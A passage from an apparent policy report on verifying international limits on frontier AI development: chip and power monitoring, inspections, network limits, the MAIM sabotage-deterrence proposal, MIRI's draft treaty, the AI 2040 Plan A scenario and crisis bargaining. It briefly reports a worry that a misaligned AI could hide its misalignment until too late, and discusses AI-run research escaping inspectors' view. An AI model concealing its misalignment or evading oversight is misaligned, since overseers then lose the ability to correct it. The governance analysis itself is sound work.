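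*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores whether the electric current flowing into a chip can reveal what it is calculating, which cameras can't show. Its measurements on an Nvidia H200 include cases in which the operator claimed to be serving users but spent part of the time training a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can check the operator's declarations against it.

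Inspectors can also check a declaration by rerunning part of the work. If an operator lies about 5% of its jobs and inspectors rerun 60 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one lie. But whoever reruns a job needs its code and data, which companies guard closely. The method also works only on chips that the inspectors know about.

Network limits work because chips training a model together have to keep exchanging what they have learned. If each exchange covers 100 billion numbers of two bytes each, it takes 64 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which MIRI would treat linked machines as a single cluster. A run with 50,000 exchanges would spend 37 days just sending data. Running a finished model to answer questions, called inference, sends so little data between groups of chips that users would hardly notice the limit. But some experimental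 training methods exchange data only once every 500 steps, which would cut the 37 days to less than two hours. The draft therefore bans research into such methods.

A device on the chip could report the chip's work directly and might eventually replace most of the inspectors. But the chip's owner may be a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time to tamper with the device. MIRI cites an estimate of two to five years to develop one that could withstand this. Existing chips would then need retrofitting, which MIRI thinks might take another one or two years. Governments could release a simpler tracking feature as a software update much sooner, but anyone with something to hide would not install it.

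### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring chips at declared sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They judge that governments could do the first two with known methods, since inspectors can always cut the power to a site they don't understand. As limits get lower, finding hidden chips is the first task to become unworkable. Sites with at least 10,000 H100s can mostly be detected if nobody is trying to hide them. If a government is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000. Their 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

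A secret site with 10,000 chips could break MIRI's 10^24 limit in about three days, but would need nearly eight years to reach North and South's limit. Enforcing MIRI's low limits therefore depends heavily on whistleblowers and spies to find what satellites miss. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancels any contract that forbids whistleblowers to talk.

Setting up inspections well before a crisis also gives governments time to prepare for them. Scher (2025), one of the draft agreement's four authors, worries in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the American and Chinese governments might each "siphon a bit off to the side" before the inspectors arrived. A long notice period would make this easier, much as the peacetime rules let Russia move landing ships through the Turkish Straits before it invaded Ukraine.

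Governments could start tracking new chips from the factory before they agreed on anything else. Every month without tracking adds chips that somebody will later have to find. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. Scher guesses that about three factories produce nearly all the main processors. China's own chip industry is smaller but growing, and the United States would probably insist on inspecting it.

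### When AI does the research

MIRI wants to restrict research because better training methods make any limit on computing less effective. Ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and MIRI doubts that monitoring them would be feasible or desirable. Some advances also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

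AI research can be done without large facilities that are easy to spot, so inspectors would have to interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. MIRI counts about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial, so it might be possible to keep track of them. Scher still calls monitoring researchers one of the plan's weak points. In the United States, a ban on publishing ideas could also violate the right to free speech. The closest precedent is the secrecy law for nuclear weapons research, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

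Scher added that this approach assumes people do the research. If AI did most of it, inspectors would have to work out what finished models were being used for, which looked to him "like a much harder problem". The draft lets companies keep running existing models because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is no longer safe if METR is right that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

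A data centre does inference whether it answers customers' questions or runs thousands of AI researchers, so inspectors could hardly tell the two uses apart with cameras or network limits. North and South's pause has the same gap, since North's company could keep using its best model to develop better training methods throughout. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit how much computing each company gives its own researchers, human or AI. Inspectors could check this only by reading the company's internal logs, which reveal far more than an electricity meter does.

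### Letting a rival inside

Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements for years, and the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies instead, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper suggests inspecting only the largest data centres, and perhaps only a random selection of racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. The MIRI draft would also limit inspections. Inspectors would have to read code at the site and could not take storage devices away, and military data centres could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks.

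China's record on outside access is mixed. It accepts routine inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But in the 1996 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, it insisted that surprise inspections be hard to approve, and an inspection under that treaty needs 30 of 51 votes on the governing council. China is reluctant to legitimise American surveillance off its coast, so it would probably be at least as wary of American inspectors in its data centres. American companies might object just as strongly, because they are ahead and so have more to lose from a leak. MIRI concedes that its plan risks exposing sensitive information.

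China would have another reason to hesitate. Under the draft, countries would gather their chips in a limited number of known places, partly so that others could disable them if the owner broke the rules. Other countries could therefore use a full register of China's AI chips as a list of targets.

The draft deals with distrust by giving both great powers a veto over challenge inspections, which need the consent of every member of its Executive Council, at first the United States and China. So if Washington suspected a secret data centre in Sichuan, Beijing could refuse the inspection. MIRI modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has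 a council of fifteen that could order an inspection by majority vote. North and South would do better to give each side a few inspections a year that the other has no right to refuse. Either could still refuse in practice, but that would be an open breach, and the other side would learn a good deal from it.

MIRI describes its numbers as guesses. In August 2025, Scher put the registration limit at eight H100s, half the figure in the November draft. MIRI also admits that no government is yet worried enough to accept the agreement, and suggests building up to it in stages, starting with declarations and secure lines of communication. A conditional treaty might fit into one of the middle stages, when inspectors and registers are in place but no limits are yet in force.

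### Schelling's observers

A team on standby for a crisis might be a cheaper alternative to resident inspectors. In the *World Politics* article *Arms Control*, Schelling (1960) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each set up a "Special Surveillance Force" to reduce crisis instability. In a crisis, its members would watch the other side's forces at that side's invitation and report home at once through channels their own government trusted. Schelling added that the two governments would first have to arrange ways to communicate with each other and within their own armed forces.

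The proposal doesn't require the two sides to like or believe each other. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of another 1960 essay, points out that ancient despots who hated one another sometimes exchanged spies on purpose so that each had reliable information. A government that is not preparing an attack wants its rival to know that. If South heard a false rumour that a laboratory in North had reached recursive self-improvement, North would have good reason to fly in South's experts the same day.

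If the rumour were true, North would have less reason to invite anyone. The experts would also have a harder job than Schelling's observers. A visitor to an airfield can see whether the bombers are being loaded, but a data centre looks much the same during a forbidden training run as at any other time. To notice a change, the team would need months of earlier meter readings and a list of the chips that ought to be there. A standby force could strengthen a system of resident inspectors but could hardly replace one.

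Schelling also warned that any such agreement can go out of date quickly. Between two conferences on a nuclear test ban, someone found a new way to disguise underground explosions, which made the ban look much harder to police. A better method of training across scattered sites could likewise make network limits harder to police. While on standby, the experts could try to evade their own side's inspectors.

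## Threatened sabotage in place of a treaty: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a way to restrain a rival that, unlike inspections of its data centres, doesn't require its consent. Under their proposal, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect other states to sabotage the project. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either superpower would have brought on its own destruction by launching a nuclear attack.

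### From spying to strikes

If only one state had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disarm nuclear powers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. They also think powerful states can stop one another from building it. The largest data centres cost billions and are hard to bury, most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a determined state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

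The proposed responses escalate in steps. States begin by spying on each other's AI projects. If one looks dangerous, they can move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the other government time to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

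Such a contest could easily become a war by mistake, so the proposal includes measures to reduce that risk. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement in which AI does all the research. Governments would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. Inspections could eventually help them tell a data centre running a dangerous project from one that only runs a chatbot.

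### A threat the attacker may want to carry out

MAIM has a trigger and a response, like a conditional commitment, but states don't have to sign anything. The pause agreement depends on North holding itself back, while MAIM depends on South stopping North from getting too far ahead, which South wants to do anyway.

In the earlier model, B can get 40 by fighting A today, or at most 20 by waiting until A is stronger. Suppose B can instead sabotage whatever is making A stronger, lowering its own payoff by 5. If A doesn't retaliate, the odds stay even and B gets 50 − 5 = 45. This is more than B gets by fighting or waiting, so B would carry out the threat even without a penalty for backing down. Turkey had similar reasons for closing the Straits.

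Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence stable, including an unmistakable attack to respond to and certainty about who launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a saboteur acts before the rival's project succeeds, not in retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if nobody could prove who was responsible. This answers the objection about attribution, but a saboteur still has to know when to act.

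### Red lines that a company can approach slowly

David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line: a rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing it, and the threatening state must be able to see when the rival crosses it and to explain it clearly in advance. The threatening state must also have the means and the will to act. The threatened consequences must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must care about consequences.

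Abecassis considers the lack of a workable red line MAIM's biggest flaw. Once thousands of AIs are running a laboratory on their own, there may be hardly any time left to stop them. A company can also reach that point in small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. A line based on what models can do isn't much better, because even developers can't reliably predict their next model's abilities, and improvements made after training can add to those abilities.

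Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. They also argue that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives another example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a collection of the arguments on both sides from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would not respond.

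Vague limits work in these cases because people give up little by staying well clear of them. A pilot can keep away from the border, but an AI company that kept well away from automated research would fall behind its competitors. A red line at full autonomy would also permit all the AI assistance that METR found at Anthropic.

Abecassis also finds the argument circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. States could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to see than a secret AI project, such as a rival's other industries, but that would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with espionage and move to inspections as the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to.

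### Acting on bad intelligence

Espionage may not track a rival's AI progress well enough for this. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which needed far less computing than its American rivals, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Chinese spies also have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories, while American spies have to watch Chinese companies that work closely with a secretive state. A government that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

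Washington could make a dangerous mistake by attacking China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary national cloud service, or by missing a new model design and doing nothing. Spying can also cause trouble, because an agent who finds out how far a rival has progressed can often steal its methods too.

Many attacks could hit the wrong target. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 200 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance. Intelligence agencies recognise 9 of the 10 but also raise the alarm over 19 of the 190 harmless projects. About two-thirds of their alarms, 19 of 28, are false. States could tolerate that rate if an alarm led to a mutual pause, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction each false alarm could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

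Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They argue that states would be just as frightened and badly informed without MAIM. They are right that the fear precedes MAIM, but a government that has announced it will attack at a certain point is under more pressure to act on doubtful evidence than one that has made no such threat.

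### Sabotage that only buys time

Developers save copies of a model during training, so a developer whose run is sabotaged may lose only the work done since the last good copy. Destroying hardware is difficult too. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly.

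Suppose North is eight months ahead and South's sabotage delays North's project by six. The lead shrinks to two months, which may be all South needs. But if North delays South's project by six months too, the lead returns to eight. Sabotage helps the weaker side only if it can do more damage than it suffers, or if both sides use the delay to negotiate.

Delay is also a weak deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, observed that a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well try. If superintelligence is worth 100 to North and it would lose 5 if the project were wrecked, North will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has at least a 95% chance of succeeding. If sabotage had only an even chance, South would have to threaten a loss of 100 to deter North, which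 would mean attacking much more than data centres. Abecassis expects MAIM to shift in this way from making the project fail to punishing the country, and considers that far more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and effort on protection, which slows its research. It may choose less risky methods if full automation would trigger an attack. And if it fortifies its laboratories and refuses to talk, other governments learn what kind of rival they face. These benefits are real but more modest than the "assured" malfunction in the name. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification.

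The weaker side could steal the leading model instead of destroying it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably do this under current security, and so might never face a large American lead. In a reply beneath their article, MAIM's defenders count theft as a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the gap.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

The attacker also has to consider how the target might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case the threat of retaliation would deter them from sabotage.

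In the example above, B gets 45 by sabotage and 20 by waiting. Now suppose there is a chance *q* that A responds with a nuclear war, which is worth −500 to B. Sabotage is still the better choice if

45(1 − *q*) − 500*q* > 20,

or if *q* is below about 4.6%. A cyberattack that nobody can trace might meet that condition, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil probably wouldn't.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression, so sabotaging it is self-defence. They expect governments to come to see it this way, even if the idea sounds absurd now, as mutual assured destruction would have in 1930. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and after two wars inspectors still can't say where its enriched uranium is.

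Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over something as apparently harmless as AI research. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the two countries might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if a rival's AI was plainly improving itself very fast. If so, the threat becomes believable only late in a takeoff, when there is least time to escalate gradually.

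Some of the less escalatory options may no longer work by then. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) prefers deterrence to racing, but warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage impractical and that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattack. That would leave missiles as the only threat, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable.

### How likely is it to work?

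Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims, assuming the United States leads in AI. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70% likely). The second is that, if China expects this, it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI development as forecast.

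There are good reasons to doubt each number. Many influential people in China seem sceptical that today's methods lead to superintelligence, and even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon. American voters would surely rather avoid a nuclear war than win an AI race, but a president might not want to look weak. The three claims are also not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight back. Raising all three estimates by 15 percentage points would make the result 48%, and lowering them by the same amount would make it 11%.

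Delaney stresses that whether MAIM would work is a separate question from whether anyone should want it to. Someone who thinks that aligning a superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war would not. They would also disagree about security at AI companies, because MAIM works better if American companies stay somewhat open to foreign spies and hackers, which conflicts with those companies' efforts to prevent theft.

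### Would agreed red lines help?

Abecassis wants earlier red lines that are easier for outsiders to see, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines, provided that inspections and the threat of sabotage back them. North and South could adopt the trigger from their pause, a research speed of three confirmed by resident inspectors. Each would then know what to avoid, and neither would have to guess the other's progress from satellite photographs.

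This would deal with most false alarms and with the circular problem that Abecassis noticed, but it would not make an attack on a nuclear power any safer. Earlier red lines are easy to monitor, but they make the threat harder to believe, because South is much less likely to risk war over a warehouse of chips than over a superintelligence about to appear. A late line is more credible but may come too late. Agreeing on the line in advance lets governments attach milder penalties to the early stages and keep sabotage for the last.

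Some work published in 2026 aims instead to make sabotage unnecessary. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, an idea they draw from what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both Mueller and Mazarr had worked with Rehman on the RAND critique of MAIM. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja treat distrust as unchangeable and never ask whether the leading state could earn some trust.

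Resilience removes the temptation to strike first, but not the rival's fear. Unlike a missile in a protected silo, a protected AI project may become more powerful over time. A rival that can no longer interfere with the project has to rely entirely on promises.

### Sabotage as a treaty's penalty

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in *Time* for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, has a draft treaty in which *Article XII* sets out a legal procedure for such attacks. If there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is building superintelligence or about to start, a member may take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal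 to the UN Security Council.

The attacker has to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. A council reviews the attack afterwards.

Sabotage has an advantage over the penalties in the model of A and B, because wrecking A's project stops A from growing stronger. But it has to come early, since a dominant A could defend itself. If members spent months on sanctions first, they might miss the chance. In a takeoff, almost every case would count as an emergency, so members would seldom try the milder steps first.

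The article relies on North keeping a promise, made years earlier, to accept an attack on its data centres without hitting back. That promise is at least as hard to believe as North's promise to pause. A country outside the treaty wouldn't even have made it. The attacker also judges for itself whether the evidence is credible, and the council reviews that judgement only after the attack.

Another weakness is that the article permits members to act but doesn't oblige them to. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its closely related draft agreement, members need not enforce the ban against outsiders, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares that agreement to a military alliance of former enemies against a common danger, and considers this a better model than a nonproliferation pact. But allies have often failed to honour their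 defence pacts. A member that felt directly threatened would have more reason to act than Britain had over the Rhineland, but the others could easily leave enforcement to someone else.

North and South could write a milder form of sabotage into their treaty. Each could let the other's resident inspectors cut the power to its largest data centres if a forbidden run continued after the 72 hours. North's soldiers could stop South's inspectors, but only by openly breaking the treaty, and South would know the same day.

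## Sign early, draft early or bargain in the crisis

North and South settled all their terms in March, eight months before they needed them. Real governments may not manage that, and people disagree about how much they should attempt. The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to conclude a full agreement before takeoff. Researchers at Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, expect no binding agreement until something has gone badly wrong, and want texts ready by then. Others expect a president and a few advisers to improvise a deal within weeks.

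### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and offers it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, report that Plan A's authors give anything like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Its core is a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

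*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the two governments would begin by declaring their computing power and pausing all new training runs while they negotiate. Alexander (2026) describes the next steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side could audit. Training would resume under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s everyone would stop again, at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to align anything smarter. AI companies would publish all their research except the model weights.

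One reason not to wait is that safety work takes longer than a crisis would allow. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a few months would probably not be enough, because a misaligned AI could hide its misalignment until it was too late. He also expects developers to have to stop and redo their work several times. Waiting would also make cheating easier, because better methods reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

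The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But 1.5% of the world's leading AI chips is about 300,000 chips. If they matched H100s, that would be nearly enough for North to break its pause in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a million chips would be untraced, which is 5% of the total. A secret project with that many chips would presumably need less time.

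*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping gives way. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own newest data centres. To make that likely, China would build them in Canada and the United States would build them in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. A government might well hesitate to put so much of its economy at risk without knowing how smaller disputes would be settled. The critique adds that the warning of an AI takeoff would come from experts who disagree with one another, whereas radar can show a missile launch.

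A Plan A co-author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even this loose arrangement is better than none. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers no deal. Under this arrangement, however, the leaders would still be bargaining in a crisis, although with inspectors in place.

China may not want the deal either. Plan A assumes that China will fear falling behind, but the same critique points out that China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and may not think an eight-month lag in AI is decisive. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president can't simply command private laboratories, Congress and the courts. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He expects American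 regulation to slow China too, since Chinese companies build on American progress.

Plan A may also come too late. The president in the scenario decides in 2028 or 2029, and Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. If the AI Futures Project's newer forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, states that want to sign early would have to do so within months and rely on cruder checks.

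### Texts on the shelf

In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding rules on the most advanced AI are close to impossible today. Washington sees no reason to constrain its own industry through a treaty, and Beijing can't accept outsiders examining its companies' model weights. A serious crisis could briefly change this. Wilkinson and colleagues don't wish for one, and they call preparing for it second best.

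They want governments to write "off-the-shelf" treaty texts now. Such a text has to meet three requirements:

1. Its core is fixed. States have already agreed on its scope, the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle compliance.
2. The rest is modular, so that negotiators can pick the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later.
3. It can rely on enforcement bodies that already exist.

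The texts would include red lines, and crossing one would trigger a prepared response. For instance, governments would have to report signs that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and having each government pass emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions.

Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of coolants that warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, so they could move relatively fast once they were. But no sudden emergency prompted them to act. The draft also amended a successful treaty that already had its own meetings and funding, and AI has no comparable treaty. The United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022, so a major power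 can take years to ratify a text even after it is adopted.

The aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear accident may be a better example. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and on 26 September governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. Negotiators needed only about four weeks that summer, partly because they could start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1985. But the convention required little of states, since a state that reports an accident gives up much less than one that stops its leading AI company.

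Wilkinson and colleagues would leave enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until the text is due to take effect. This makes drafting possible while nobody feels urgency, but North and South would probably quarrel about those questions in November.

### What three earlier crises suggest

The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the report's most encouraging case. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so their governments wanted much the same thing. Officials understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. One lasting result resembles a conditional commitment. Regulators score the world's largest banks, and any bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules but had to accept them.

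In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. A researcher halted it that evening by buying a web domain. Britain's new cyber security centre could coordinate the response because people trusted its technical skill, and the government then reorganised how it handled such attacks. Very little changed internationally, since no international body was responsible for handling them.

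COVID-19 did far more damage and produced less cooperation than either. Governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. Countries improvised separately and competed for vaccines. They have since adopted a pandemic agreement, but its most important provisions are non-binding or missing.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, and it strikes a field with respected experts and working institutions. This is plausible, but the three crises differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them which condition matters most. The main reforms prompted by the 2008 crisis also came after the emergency. Leaders endorsed the new capital rules for banks in November 2010, more than two years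 after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Governments might not have two years to learn from an AI takeoff.

### Two to four weeks of improvisation

Some people who work on verification think a president will ignore superintelligence until an alarming event, and will then respond much as Kennedy did to the Cuban missile crisis. They expect two to four weeks of hurried dealmaking. The leading American companies would sign a voluntary charter setting out what they won't do and how they will check one another. Washington and Beijing would then make an interim deal, lasting about three months and resting mostly on executive action. It would restrict the few data centres large enough to train an AI capable of recursive self-improvement. Spies, satellites and inspectors would verify compliance, because officials already trust them. The two governments would use the three months to build a more durable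 arrangement.

By one estimate from this camp, China would need ten to fourteen months to catch up with American companies if they stopped. The United States could therefore begin slowing down before China agreed, but it would not want to slow down much on its own.

The same people argue that much of current verification research is premature. Fewer than a hundred people work on it full time, and they expect a deal to raise that number at least a hundredfold. Tamper-proof chips and cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained could wait until then. They think today's researchers should prepare things a government could use on the first day, such as inspection routines, records of chip sales, and a memo for the president on what to offer China.

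In reply, one researcher would go further and choose limits that are easy to inspect. Without learning any secrets, an inspector could see at a glance whether a large data centre had the fast cables needed for a big training run. This would not stop the owner from researching better methods, however. Another researcher defends some longer-term work, especially on prototypes that governments could install soon after an interim deal, but agrees that cryptographic proofs are less urgent. A third could think of only about two weeks of useful preparation.

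A fourth thinks it would be simpler and safer to pause now than to promise to pause later at exactly the right moment. That objection applies to every conditional commitment, including North and South's. The usual answer is that governments unwilling to pause today may still accept a promise that requires little of them until the trigger is met.

The claim that advanced methods can wait looks too strong. Money can speed up research, but the rapid development of COVID vaccines, the model for this part of the plan, drew on years of earlier work. If the equipment takes one to two years, as Alexander thinks, the governments would have to renew a three-month deal three to seven times in that period. If each renewal had a 90% chance, the deal's chance of lasting that long would be between 48% (0.9⁷) and 73% (0.9³). Work that made the equipment ready a year sooner would remove four of those renewals.

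### When the crisis is short, disputed or one-sided

The three positions leave different amounts of work for the crisis itself.

| Position | Ready beforehand | Still to do in the crisis | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign early | Obligations, inspectors, a first response | Carry out the response and settle new disputes | Days, as with North and South's 72 hours |
| Draft early | Agreed wording, red lines, institutions with a mandate | Decide whether to sign, and who enforces | Perhaps weeks, judging by 1986 |
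| Bargain in the crisis | Briefings and ordinary intelligence | Nearly everything | Two to four weeks for a first deal, on its supporters' estimate |

Signing early, drafting early and bargaining in the crisis might each work if governments have three months, but only a signed agreement is likely to work within a week, unless the leaders are as lucky as Kennedy and Khrushchev. Talks on an improvised deal would also start late, because somebody has to persuade the president first. One critic of the idea thinks persuading the president is the main obstacle, and doubts that President Trump could be persuaded at all.

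Disputes about the cause could use up much of the time. Governments took months to formally blame North Korea for the WannaCry attack, and they never agreed on the origin of COVID-19. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and public attribution, which may work among allies but seem unlikely between Washington and Beijing in the first week. A trigger based on a measurement, like North and South's, avoids part of the problem because the two governments needn't agree on why research has sped up.

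A takeoff also fails the Chatham House test of equal harm. When a company in North pulls ahead, South is frightened and North may be delighted. Suppose carrying on would mean a loss of 30 for South and 2 for North. A pause would prevent those losses but impose new ones of 5 on North and 1 on South. Pausing would reduce the two countries' combined losses by 26, but leave North worse off by 3. An improvised deal would have to compensate North. A finished draft would save time without changing North's calculation. A signed promise would change that calculation if North would lose at least 3 by breaking it.

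Under the general law of treaties, a state that has only helped draft a treaty has no obligations under it, but a state that has signed and not yet ratified should not defeat the treaty's purpose. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that whether any draft is used will depend on political will at the time. Drafting could still reveal, before the crisis, which obligations the other side would never accept.

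### Signing the wrong terms

Signing early carries the opposite risk, that the parties bind themselves to terms that later stop making sense. For example, a limit agreed in 2023 on pretraining alone would have largely missed reasoning models. Plan A avoids this risk by leaving the rules open for later bargaining, so it has little to offer when the presidents disagree.

Kokotajlo proposes continual contact rather than a single signed treaty. He compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in touch all the time. Those officials could correct mistakes quickly. But the wartime allies had a visible common enemy, and their cooperation broke down soon after they defeated it.

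A milder response also makes a mistake less harmful. The American think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into other work, such as building applications.

The governments could also sign some parts and only draft others. They could sign the terms for inspectors and chip records, which take longest to set up and do little harm if the trigger turns out to be badly chosen, along with a short automatic pause of perhaps two weeks. The terms for any longer pause could stay in draft and be revised on a set date each year, and negotiators would finish them during the two weeks. This would give the improvisers some of the time they need, and North might accept it because it would lose little of its lead in two weeks.

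### Practising the crisis

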